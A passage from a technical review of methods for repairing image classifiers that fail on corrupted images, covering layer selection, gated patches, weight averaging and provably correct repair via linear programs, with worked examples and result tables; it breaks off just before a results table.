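The best layer to update is less consistent in vision transformers. In *ZOTTA* (2026), a method for test-time adaptation, updating layers 3 to 5 of a transformer worked better than updating all of them, and changing the first layer reduced accuracy. Lee and colleagues had found that tuning the first layer of a transformer worked best for microscope images from a new hospital, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 92.3% for tuning every layer, but that lead shrank to half a percentage point with a different optimiser.

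Changing a little in every layer may work better than changing a lot in one. *Mint* (2025) adapted a transformer to CIFAR-10-C by updating only its normalisation layers, which rescale the features at many points in the network. Accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 63.6% for updating the first layer and 63.4% for the last block. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) replaced part of a model's internal response to a corrupted image with its response to the clean one. Choosing the parts by their size or variability helped little or not at all compared with choosing at random, so the damage seems to be widely spread in multimodal LLMs. However, these selection rules were not based on where the corruption acted, and failures might provide that information.

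The number of labels also affects which layers to update. In *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which learns from one label at a time, updating only the final classification layer was the most stable choice, and changing intermediate or deeper layers often reduced accuracy. One label may be too little to retrain a feature detector, even when the corruption damages the early features. Methods also differ in how they use gradients to choose layers. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) adapts the layer with the smallest gradient, on the grounds that it needs the least change, while Auto-RGN favours layers with large relative gradients.

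A developer may not need failures to choose the layers. *FORGE* (2026), a method for small devices, ranks layers on one set of simulated corruptions and tests the ranking on others. Five of the six most important layers were the same for both sets. On CIFAR-10-C, recalibrating the best eight layers recovered 19.6 points of accuracy, while recalibrating all 21 recovered 18.4. Three layers gave about 93% of the full recovery. FORGE adapts to unlabelled images, so these results may not hold for fine-tuning on labelled failures. If they do, a developer could choose the layers before deployment and save the failures for training them.

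Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how much each layer can change instead of choosing between layers. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 1%. *Uniformity First* (2025) used LoRA to adapt a vision-language model to corrupted images because updating the whole image encoder makes it forget what it had learned. *GaRA-SAM* (2025) trained low-rank additions to a model that outlines objects, using degraded images, and they outperformed an earlier method designed for robustness. The paper also tested how rank affects performance under different corruptions, and its final method adjusts the rank to each input.

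## Keeping the original model and adding a correction

A low-rank addition leaves the original weights intact but changes how the network processes every image, including clean ones. Other methods try to preserve the original network's behaviour on clean images. Some apply a correction only to images that seem to need it, some restore the image before classifying it, and some average the weights of the original and repaired networks.

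### PatchNAS

Fang and colleagues designed PatchNAS for networks already in use. They freeze the network and add a patch, a small second network that can correct the output of one stage of the first. (A stage is a group of consecutive layers that work at the same resolution.)

To find the stage that needs correcting, they attach a probe to each one. A probe is a small classifier that tries to name the object from that stage's features alone, and it learns to do so from clean training images. The score for stage i on an image x with correct label y is its Fisher information:

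F_i(x) = average over weights θ in stage i of [ ∂ log p_i(y | x) / ∂θ ]²

Here p_i(y | x) is the probability that probe i assigns to the correct class. A high score means small changes to the stage's weights would change this probability a lot. PatchNAS treats the stage with the highest score as the faulty one.

The score also tends to be high when the network is wrong. With the usual softmax output, if p is the probability of the correct class, log p changes at a rate of 1 − p as that class's logit rises. This rate is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.9 when p is 0.1, so its square is 81 times as large in the second case.

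Computing F_i requires the correct label, which a network in use does not have. Fang and colleagues therefore train a gate to predict the scores from the features, using equal numbers of failures and normal images. If the predicted scores add up to more than a threshold, the patch corrects the stage with the highest one. Suppose the predictions for three stages are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the threshold is 1.0. The sum is 1.5, so the gate fires and the patch acts on the second stage. If M is the input to that stage and S(M) its usual output, the new output is

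S(M) + K(M)

where K is the patch. When the gate does not fire, the network computes exactly what it did before.

An architecture search chooses the operations inside the patch. It samples 200 candidates and keeps the one that does best at working out how far an image has been rotated, restoring its colours and reassembling its shuffled pieces. These tasks need no human labels, so the search uses unlabelled images from the new environment. The patch then trains on the labelled failures and on the clean training images that trigger the gate.

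Fang and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny-ImageNet, repairing each for the 15 standard corruptions, one at a time. They used only 100 labelled failures on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, but the search could also use half of all the corrupted images without their labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out failures, averaged over the corruptions.

| Network | AugMix (%) | DeepRepair (%) | PatchNAS (%) | Corruptions on which PatchNAS was best | Size of the additions (% of network) |
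|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 26.1 | 31.2 | 37.4 | 12 | 13 |
| WideResNet | 24.2 | 31.9 | 35.1 | 9 | 8 |
| DenseNet | 25.6 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 7 | 23 |
| MobileNetV2 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 21.2 | not tested | 23.3 | 8 | 8 |

PatchNAS had the best average on every network, but its lead is less consistent than the averages suggest. On DenseNet, PatchNAS fixed 47.6% of the pixelation failures and DeepRepair fixed only 15.3%. This difference accounts for PatchNAS's whole average lead over DeepRepair on that network. DeepRepair fixed 60.3% in its own study, which used ten times as many failures. When the failures came from all 15 corruptions at once, PatchNAS led clearly on AllConvNet, was level with FSGMix on DenseNet and trailed AugMix on WideResNet (30.3% against 34.6%).

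The benefit of the search is unknown because there was no comparison with a patch of fixed design. In DARTSRepair, retraining mattered far more than the architecture.

The main practical advantages are speed and smaller downloads. PatchNAS repaired most of the networks within ten minutes, while several baselines took hours, and a device in use needs to download only the additions. That time excludes the probes and the search, which Fang and colleagues propose to prepare in advance. However, the search needs images from the new environment, so it cannot start until the device has recorded some.

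### The arithmetic of gate errors

Fang and colleagues state that PatchNAS will not reduce performance on clean images. Freezing the network does not guarantee this, because the gate can still fire on a clean image. They report only the combined accuracy on clean and corrupted images, which can rise even if clean accuracy falls.

Let f be the fraction of clean images on which the gate fires. On those images, let a₀ be the accuracy of the original network and a₁ the accuracy with the patch. Then

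change in clean accuracy = f · (a₁ − a₀)

For example, a network might get 95% of 10,000 clean images right, with a gate that fires on 5% of them, or 500 images. The gate is designed to flag likely mistakes, so these images will be harder than average, and the original network might get 300 of them right. Clean accuracy then rises to 95.5% if the patched network gets 350 of the 500 right, but falls to 93.5% if it gets only 150 right.

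The loss can never exceed f, so a gate that rarely fires on clean images offers protection. We can estimate f for PatchNAS from the size of its training sets. The patch for AllConvNet trained on 2,847 images. Subtracting the 100 failures leaves 2,747 clean images that triggered the gate, or 5.5% of the 50,000-image training set. The same calculation gives about 5% for WideResNet and just over 3% for the other two networks. The rate on new clean images may be higher, because networks are usually less certain about images they have not trained on.

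Whether the patch helps overall also depends on how common the corruption is. Suppose the gate fires on 90% of foggy images and the patch raises accuracy on those from 50% to 80%, an average gain of 27 points across all foggy images. If accuracy on clean images falls by 1.5 points, as in the example, the patch breaks even when one image in 19 is foggy. If only one in 100 is foggy, overall accuracy falls by about 1.2 points. Raising the gate's threshold would reduce the harm to clean images but leave more foggy ones uncorrected.

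### Two methods called DeepPatch

Hao Bu and Meng Sun presented *DeepPatch* at the DeepTest workshop in 2023. It is the method mentioned earlier that does not need the original training data. It keeps the original network for clean images and adds a retrained copy for corrupted ones. An additional classifier, called the arbiter, selects which of the two processes each image. In tests on 15 corruptions and four networks, *DeepPatch* outperformed three baselines in most cases.

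The arbiter separates clean images from corrupted ones, whereas PatchNAS's gate selects images the original network is likely to get wrong. The copy therefore also receives corrupted images that the original network would have classified correctly. The calculation for gate errors applies to the arbiter too, and a clean image sent to the copy by mistake could be misclassified because the copy was retrained only on corrupted images. Training the arbiter also requires some clean images, though they need not come from the original training data.

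Wei, Wang, Ashraf and Chan published a different method in the same year, also called *DeepPatch*. They describe their subject as adversarial examples, but their test images were blurred, rotated or shifted, with no attacker involved. Their method adds replacements for a quarter of the network's filters and uses a gate to choose, for each image, between the original filters and the replacements. Their results show how such a gate behaves as a corruption gets stronger. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 images with increasing Gaussian blur, alongside that of a network whose weights were all fine-tuned on images chosen by RobOT, a method for selecting test cases.

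| Blur strength (σ) | Original (%) | Fine-tuned throughout (%) | Gated filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93.5 | 85.7 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 91.4 | 85.2 | 91.4 |
| 1.0 | 40.5 | 81.4 | 61.5 |
| 1.5 | 21.7 | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| 2.0 | 17.6 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| 3.0 | 15.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

The gated network kept its clean accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole network lowered it by eight points. But the gated network did worse at σ = 1.0 than at σ = 1.5, probably because the gate missed much of the milder blur, which can still greatly reduce accuracy. If the replacement filters would have classified about 80% of the σ = 1.0 images correctly, a score of 61.5% means that only about half of those images reached them.

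Across six networks, the gated version lost at most 0.8 points of clean accuracy. AR2 changes the weights directly, without a gate, yet the ImageNet networks that Zhang and colleagues repaired with it lost at most 0.6 points. A gate therefore does not seem to be the only way to protect clean accuracy, although the studies used different data and networks.

Wei and colleagues also tested an older method, DeepCorrect, which freezes the original weights and trains only added units. It has no gate, so every image passes through these units. When DeepCorrect corrected a quarter of the filters in the ResNet-32, clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 56.6%, even though the original weights were unchanged. Wei and colleagues attribute much of the problem to DeepCorrect moving the corrected channels to a new position, which means the next layer's frozen weights receive the channels in the wrong order.

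### Correcting the input

A correction can also act on the image and leave the classifier alone. Xiao, Lin and colleagues, in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (2022), replace an altered image with a similar one from the training set. Their tool, InputReflector, uses two extra networks that turn images into lists of numbers, so that it can measure the distance between images. The first network sorts each new image by its distance d from the nearest training image, using two thresholds:

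- If d is below the lower threshold, the original classifier handles the image as usual.
- If d lies between the two thresholds, the image counts as altered but recognisable.
- If d is above the upper threshold, the tool raises an alarm and gives no label.

For an altered image, the second network finds the nearest training image, and the tool returns that image's label. The second network learns to place images of the same class close together, so a blurred dress should land near other dresses. The original classifier never processes the retrieved image, so the method amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier for altered inputs.

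Xiao and colleagues trained the extra networks on blurred images and tested them on blur, brightness, contrast, zoom, rotation and shear. Average accuracy on clean and altered images together was 80.1%, 30.8 points above the original classifiers. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because they increased the alteration to each image until the original classifier began to fail. Retraining the classifier with blurred images is a fairer comparison. It reached 79.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Input reflection was also slower, taking 2.86 seconds per image compared with 0.98.

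The sorting step was much less reliable on CIFAR-10 than on simpler images of digits and clothing. With a threshold that caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images, it labelled only 20 to 41% of clean images as clean, depending on the classifier. The rest would have gone to the nearest-neighbour step, so f would have been at least 0.59. The thresholds actually used were less strict and caught about three quarters of the altered images.

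Even a high f does little harm if the alternative is as accurate as the original. In one version of the tool, the extra networks had also trained on adversarial examples, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly for all three classifiers, for example from 81.6% to 83.0% for a ResNet-20.

More recent work restores the image itself. *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing* (2025) places an image-repair network in front of a camera-based driving system. One version learns from matched pairs of corrupted and clean images, and another from unmatched collections, which are easier to gather. If such a network processes every frame, then f = 1, and the driving system does not receive any detail that the network removes from a clean frame.

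### Averaging the original and repaired weights

Averaging needs neither a gate nor a second network in use. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original network and θ₁ those of the repaired one. The combined network has weights

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where α = 0 gives the original and α = 1 gives the repaired network. If a weight was 0.2 before the repair and 0.6 after it, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.4. Trying another α requires no further training.

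Plotting clean accuracy against target accuracy for every α gives a curve that joins the two networks. Averaging is worthwhile when this curve lies above the straight line between them, because any point on the line can be reached without averaging, by sending a random share α of the images to the repaired network and the rest to the original.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models can give accuracy well above the average of the two models' accuracies. They named the method WiSE-FT and tested it on CLIP, a model that learned from captioned web images and can classify pictures from written class names. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there but lowered its average accuracy on five related test sets, which include sketches, artworks and unusual photographs.

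| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five related sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Midpoint of the straight line | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged network beat both the original and the fine-tuned network on both measures, probably in part because each of the two tended to be more confident on the kind of image it handled better. Wortsman and colleagues showed this for fine-tuning of the last layer alone, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. For example, if the original network scores a picture of a cat as 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the fine-tuned network scores it as 1 and 1.5, the averages are 2.5 and 1.25, so the averaged network correctly chooses "cat". When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the outputs,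 and why it still works is an open question.

The two networks must also share part of their training. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting weights usually gives accuracy no better than chance. A repair that fine-tunes the original network meets this condition, though a large change could still move the weights too far from the original for averaging to work. ArchRepair and DARTSRepair replace parts of the architecture, so many of the old weights have no counterpart to average with.

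Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, applied the same formula to a problem closer to repair. Their method, PAINT, fine-tunes CLIP on a task it does badly, such as reading house numbers, and chooses α using held-out images from both that task and one CLIP already does well. On nine such tasks, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

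Stopping the fine-tuning early or penalising large changes to the weights gave the same trade-offs, but those methods need a new training run for each setting. PAINT worked better on larger models, and less well on ResNets than on transformers of similar size. This is a reason for caution, since most repair studies use small convolutional networks. Choosing α also takes data, so someone with 1,000 failures would have to keep some of them out of training.

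PAINT may also help with repairs for several corruptions. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all nine tasks together and then averaged its weights with the original model's, it came within half a point of nine specialised models. Fine-tuning nine models separately and averaging them worked less well.

### Weight arithmetic tested on corruptions

Fewer studies have tested weight averaging on simulated corruptions, and none of those below traces the curve for a network repaired from a small failure set. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) trained a line of networks at once and tested its midpoint on ImageNet-C. The midpoint usually lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy than an ordinary network did. Both ends of the line learned from the same kind of data, so the result is little evidence of how well combining an original network with a repaired one would work.

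Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, measured how editing classifiers for other purposes affected their robustness to corruption. For example, they edited classifiers to recognise vehicles on snow, then tested them on ImageNet-C. The edited networks tended to be less robust than the originals. Fine-tuning a single layer and then averaging it with the original reduced robustness less than doing the same with the whole network.

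The most direct test is by Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*. They tried to isolate the part of a network's weights that protects it against one corruption. Starting from the same pretrained weights, they trained one network on clean images and another on corrupted ones. Let v be the change in weights from clean training and v_c the change from corrupted training. The signature for corruption c is what remains of v_c after removing the part that points in the direction of v:

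R_c = v_c − (projection of v_c onto v)

In a model with only two weights, v = (2, 0) and v_c = (3, 1) give R_c = (0, 1). Subtracting v from v_c would give (1, 1), which still contains some of the clean-training direction. In the experiments, neither plain subtraction nor starting from random weights produced effective signatures.

Adding α · R_c to the clean network makes it more robust to corruption c, and a larger α strengthens the effect. Most of the signature is in the early layers. In a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the first five layers accounted for more than 65% of the signature's size, so Cai and colleagues stored and added only that part. This is consistent with the finding that tuning early layers works well for corruptions. Signatures for the same corruption were also similar across datasets, which suggests that a developer could prepare one on public images and add it to a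 network trained on other data.

Removing the signature restores the original network exactly, so Cai and colleagues describe the method as losing no clean accuracy. This holds only while the signature is off, because clean images that arrive while it is on go through the altered network. Someone has to decide when to add the signature. That decision is a manual form of gating, and the same calculation applies to its errors as to those of an automatic gate.

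*LARV* (2026) also treats the shallow layers differently from the rest. It rescales the layers of a merged network according to their depth, reducing the influence of the shallow ones. This improved average accuracy on seven types of corruption under all four merging rules tested, without retraining. The signatures add to the shallow layers instead, but the two results need not conflict. The signatures' additions come from training on corrupted images, whereas ordinary merging can disturb the shallow layers without making them more robust.

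Averaging is also used beyond images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late version of a language model from the same fine-tuning run, to combine the variety of the early version's answers with the late version's accuracy on a single attempt.

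## What has been proved about repair and its costs

Some of the repairs described so far lowered clean accuracy by several points, most lowered it by less than one, and a few raised it. Experiments rarely show whether a loss was avoidable. Proofs can show this more clearly, but only for very simple models. Other proofs concern the repaired images themselves. Since 2021, several methods have guaranteed that the repaired network will classify certain inputs correctly.

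### When one model can serve clean and corrupted images

A repair that cares about both kinds of image minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_clean(θ) + λ · L_corrupted(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A natural choice for λ is the share of corrupted images expected in use. The choice hardly matters if some θ minimises both losses at once, but otherwise each λ gives a different compromise.

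Suppose a model tells dark objects from bright ones by a single brightness value x, and both kinds are equally common. In clean pictures, dark objects have x = 1 and bright ones have x = 3. Haze adds 2 to every value, so hazy dark objects have x = 3 and hazy bright ones have x = 5. A model that answers "bright" above a threshold of 2 gets all the clean pictures right but only half of the hazy ones. Moving the threshold to 4 reverses this. If a fraction λ of the pictures are hazy, the overall error is 0.5λ for the first threshold and 0.5(1 − λ) for the second, so the first is better when fewer than half of the pictures are hazy. No rule based on x alone can avoid this trade-off, because an object with x = 3 is bright in a clean picture and dark in a hazy one.

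If the model also has a second feature h, which is 1 in hazy pictures and 0 in clean ones, the linear rule "answer bright if x − 2h is above 2" classifies every picture correctly. Training only on clean pictures would not have taught the model to use h, because h was always 0. Changing the weight on h from 0 to −2 repairs the model and leaves its output on every clean picture unchanged.

Photographs are usually more like the second case. A photograph of a dog in fog does not look like a clear picture of a cat, and people can name the animal in both. A large network should therefore be able to classify both clear and corrupted images accurately. Rusak and colleagues' noise training gained ten points on ImageNet-C while losing 0.2 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that a network nearly can. When a repair loses much more clean accuracy than that, the cause is more likely to be the data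 or the training procedure.

### How correctly labelled data can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that extra training examples can increase clean error even when their labels are correct and some rule predicts all the data perfectly. They studied linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, where many rules fit the training data exactly and the standard procedure picks the one with the smallest weights.

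A small example of our own shows the effect. The true rule is y = 2a + c, for inputs with three features a, b and c. The few clean training examples all have a = b = 0, so they determine only the weight on c, and the smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1). We then add one corrupted example with a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and the correct answer, 2. Now any weights fit if the first two add up to 2 and the third is 1. The smallest such weights are (1, 1, 1), which give a and b equal weight even though only a affects y.

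Whether this hurts depends on how much a and b vary in clean data generally. If they are uncorrelated, with average squares of 0.1 and 1, the average squared error on new clean data is

0.1 · (w_a − 2)² + 1 · w_b²

This was 0.4 before the corrupted example and is 1.1 after it.

The remedy is robust self-training, in which the original model first predicts labels for a large pool of unlabelled clean data. The new model must fit all the labelled examples exactly and otherwise stay as close as it can to those predictions. In the example, the pool shows that changing the weight on b alters predictions on clean data ten times as much as changing the weight on a. The new weights are about (1.82, 0.18, 1), and the clean error falls to 0.04.

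Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited unlabelled data and noise-free labels, this procedure never raises clean error in linear regression. This is because, when the distance between two models is measured by how much their answers differ on clean data, the new model is the closest to the original among all the models that fit the labelled examples. The true rule also fits those examples, so the new model cannot be further from it than the original was.

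In experiments on CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy for rotations and adversarial perturbations. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and the experiments did not involve fog or noise. Still, the method is easy to adapt to repair. A developer who has lost the original labels may still have many clean images, and the unrepaired network can label them. AR2 similarly keeps the repaired network's activation maps on clean images close to the original ones.

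### How fine-tuning distorts features

The training procedure can also make a model less robust. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning a whole pretrained network with training only its last layer. On ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new data of the kind used for training, but about 7 points less accurate on data of a different kind.

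They explain this with a two-layer linear network like the one in Lee and colleagues' second proof. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found good features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new task needs v = 2. Fine-tuning starts from v = 1, on examples that all have x₂ = 0. Gradient descent raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, which happens when both are about 1.41. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0, so the two features are no longer in proportion. The network now responds correctly to x₁, but its response to x₂ is 1.41 when it should be 2.

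Training the last layer first avoids this. With b₁ and b₂ frozen, v rises to 2 and the network is right in both directions. Training all the weights afterwards then changes nothing, because no error remains. In the experiments, this two-step procedure beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on different data.

The two-step procedure probably helps less in repair. The distortion comes from starting with a last layer that doesn't suit the task, but a network under repair keeps its classes and already has a last layer that suits its features on clean images. Training that layer first on failures could make it worse for clean images. Lee and colleagues also showed that a last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost to a corruption. The two-step procedure makes most sense when a repair attaches a new last layer, for example because the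 developer has changed the list of classes.

### Turning repair into a linear program

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a method that can guarantee a repair will fix particular pictures, which none of the earlier results does. The method takes a list of inputs with their correct labels and returns either a network that classifies all of them correctly or a proof that no repair of the chosen kind exists.

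Ordinary networks are difficult to repair because a weight affects both how large a unit's value is and which inputs switch the unit on. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, doubling a single weight made one stretch of the network's output steeper and moved the start of that stretch from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The output can therefore bend suddenly as a weight changes, and finding the right change becomes intractable even for one layer.

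Their solution is to keep two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and decides which units are on. The value channel computes the output using those on and off settings, and the repair changes only this copy. Let Δ be the change to one layer of the value channel, and let J_x be the matrix of rates at which the outputs for input x respond to it. Then

N′(x) = N(x) + J_x · Δ

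This equation is exact for changes of any size, because no unit can switch on or off.

In their running example, the network's output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. With Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ as the changes to three numbers in the first layer, the conditions are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

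The smallest total change that satisfies both conditions is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. Minimising a linear measure of size under linear conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. For a classifier, the correct class must score at least as high as every other class, so repairing 100 digits with ten possible labels requires 900 conditions.

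For a finite list of images, the guarantee adds little, because anyone can run a fine-tuned network on the same list and check whether it gets every image right. The linear program does add a proof of impossibility when no solution exists, and it finds the smallest change to the weights. A smaller change should disturb other images less, but this isn't guaranteed.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong, using a network with 93.6% clean accuracy on nine classes. Repairing the network on all 752 photographs lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 for two versions of fine-tuning. The 5.3 figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the layer whose repair lowered accuracy least, and that layer was chosen using the same clean images that measured the drop. Fine-tuning adjusted all the layers at once, so it didn't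 involve choosing a layer. For two of the ten layers, the solver proved that no repair existed.

### Repairing every strength of fog between two pictures

The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Let I be a clean handwritten digit and I_f the same digit in fog. The blends

(1 − t) · I + t · I_f, for t from 0 to 1

form a line from one to the other, with fog that thickens as t grows. A ReLU network is linear on short segments of such a line and bends only where a unit switches on or off. The repair leaves these bends in place because it doesn't touch the activation channel. On each segment the repaired output therefore still moves in a straight line, and if the correct class wins at both ends of a segment, it wins everywhere in between. It is enough to repair the ends of the segments. For 100 lines, this came to 16,024 points.

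The three-layer network was 96.5% accurate on clean images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but only 19.5% accurate on 10,000 foggy ones. The table lists the gain in accuracy on the foggy test digits, then the loss on clean ones, both in percentage points. Fine-tuning used random samples from the same lines, at two learning rates.

| Lines repaired | Guaranteed, layer 2 | Guaranteed, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
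|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 4.2 / 56.0 | 27.5 / 8.3 |
| 25 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 22.4 / 36.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 |
| 50 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | −8.2 / 85.2 | 55.8 / 4.7 |
| 100 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 60.0 / 3.2 |

With only ten lines, the guaranteed repair was clearly better. From 25 lines on, fine-tuning at the lower rate fixed many more of the unseen foggy digits. With 100 lines, it reached 79.5% accuracy on fog, compared with 65.5% for the better of the two guaranteed repairs, and it lost less clean accuracy than that repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the generalisation of fine-tuning as slightly better in some scenarios, which understates a 14-point lead. Their stronger argument is that guaranteed repair is more reliable, since fine-tuning at the higher rate ruined the network and the linear program has no learning rate to set.

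The guarantee covers every blend on the listed lines, but not thicker fog on the same digits or any fog on a new digit. After the best guaranteed repair, the model still misclassified about a third of the new foggy digits.

### Keeping the original architecture

A network with two channels is no longer an ordinary network, and a simple implementation doubles its size. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for the second channel. Its tool, APRNN, edits the original weights and makes the problem linear again by adding conditions that fix each unit as on or off for the listed inputs. APRNN can change the weights of one layer and the biases (constants added to each unit's input) of that layer and all later ones.

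In one example, a network gives 0.25 for the input −1.5 and −0.25 for −0.5, and both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Only one hidden unit is on for these inputs, so the output is 0.5 · (w · x) + d, with w = −1 and d = −0.5. As long as w · x stays positive for both inputs, the output is linear in w and d. Setting w = −0.4 and d = −0.2 gives outputs of 0.1 and −0.1. Because the solver requires w · x to stay positive, it may miss a repair that needs a unit to switch on or off.

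Tao and colleagues repaired three digit classifiers using 100 foggy images and tested them on 9,000 others. The table again shows the gain on fog and the loss on clean digits, in points. REASSURE is an earlier method that adds a small patch network for the area immediately around each listed input.

| Network (layers × width) | APRNN | Sotoudeh and Thakur | REASSURE | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
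| 3 × 100 | 31.5 / 1.3 | 23.3 / 2.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 9 × 100 | 19.1 / 2.7 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 9 × 200 | 24.7 / 1.4 | 6.6 / 3.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The last column is the most informative. A lookup table stores the 100 foggy images with their labels and overrides the network when one of them appears. It meets the guarantee, loses no clean accuracy and takes less than a second to build, but it fixes no other foggy image. A guarantee on listed images is therefore not evidence of robustness to the corruption. As with any other repair, that evidence has to come from the test on other images. All three networks started below 20% accuracy on those images, so even the best APRNN repair left nearly half of them wrong.

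APRNN also scaled to two large ImageNet networks, where the two-channel method ran out of memory. Tao and colleagues repaired each network for 50 misclassified photographs with fog of severity 3, then tested it on the same photographs at the other four severities. Accuracy on these 200 images rose by 19 points (38 images) for a ResNet-152 and 23 points (46 images) for a VGG19, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 and 0.02 points. These results show only that a repair for one strength of fog partly carries over to other strengths in the same photograph. Whether it helps with new photographs in fog remains untested.

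Tao and colleagues also repaired a network over whole regions of inputs. They took five foggy eights, rotated each to seven angles from −30 to 30 degrees, and required the answer "8" for every possible blend of the seven copies. A blend of two rotated digits looks like a double exposure, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the angles in between. Even so, the repair raised accuracy on one-degree steps from 36% to 99%, and on other foggy eights from 37% to 98%. Both tests consist entirely of eights, however, so a network that had learned to call every foggy digit an eight would also pass them. Clean accuracy did not fall, but a test on the other nine digits in fog would have been needed to rule this out.

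### Guarantees around each image

*ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended guaranteed repair to adversarial attacks. The guarantee covers a ball around each listed image, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius r. The method adds a patch network for each ball. A verification tool computes an upper limit on how far each wrong class could outscore the right one anywhere in the ball, and training lowers this limit. Once the limit is below zero for every wrong class, the repair is proved for the whole ball. If the limit stays too loose, the method splits the region in two and bounds each half separately.

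On digits, AdvRepair lost no measurable clean accuracy, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lost between 26 and 77 points on the smallest network. AdvRepair's proof does not always succeed. Its results include repair rates of 94 to 99.6% for that network at the largest radius, although Chi and colleagues attribute a perfect repair rate to the method's construction. If AdvRepair runs out of attempts, it returns its best network without a guarantee. For the larger CIFAR-10 networks, it works on internal features and estimates their range by sampling, so those repairs have no guarantee either.

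These balls suit attacks better than corruptions. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, fog that lightens a dark background by 0.2 moves an image outside a ball of radius 0.1. Outside the balls, AdvRepair applies the ten patches that seem most relevant from those trained for the class the original network predicts. That class is usually correct for a clean image, but if fog makes the network mistake a 7 for a 5, AdvRepair applies patches meant to defend fives, which could reinforce the mistake. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong initial prediction can lead to inappropriate patches, and they treat errors with causes other than attacks as beyond their scope.

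### Moving the features to where they should be

The linear programs work best on the last few layers, because changing an early layer disturbs which units are on in all the later ones. For corruptions, however, Lee and colleagues found that changing the early layers works best. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore divided the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and repaired only the extractor. Their method, ProRepair, first finds a small box of feature values that the classifier provably labels correctly. It then trains the extractor until the failing input's features satisfy the required condition.

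Suppose there are two features, the correct class wins when h₁ > h₂, and a foggy image has features (1.0, 1.3). ProRepair places a box of radius 0.1 around this point and finds that some points in it are misclassified. It moves the centre to the most promising corner of the box, (1.1, 1.2), and checks again. Two moves later the centre is at (1.3, 1.0). The lowest h₁ in this box is 1.2 and the highest h₂ is 1.1, so every point in it is classified correctly. If training brings the image's features into this box, the repaired network must classify the image correctly.

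Ma and colleagues tested the method on 14 corruptions from MNIST-C, a collection of degraded MNIST digits, and on the collection's unaltered digits. Each repair used 100 images. The table lists a six-layer network's accuracy on new images of the target kind, followed by its clean accuracy.

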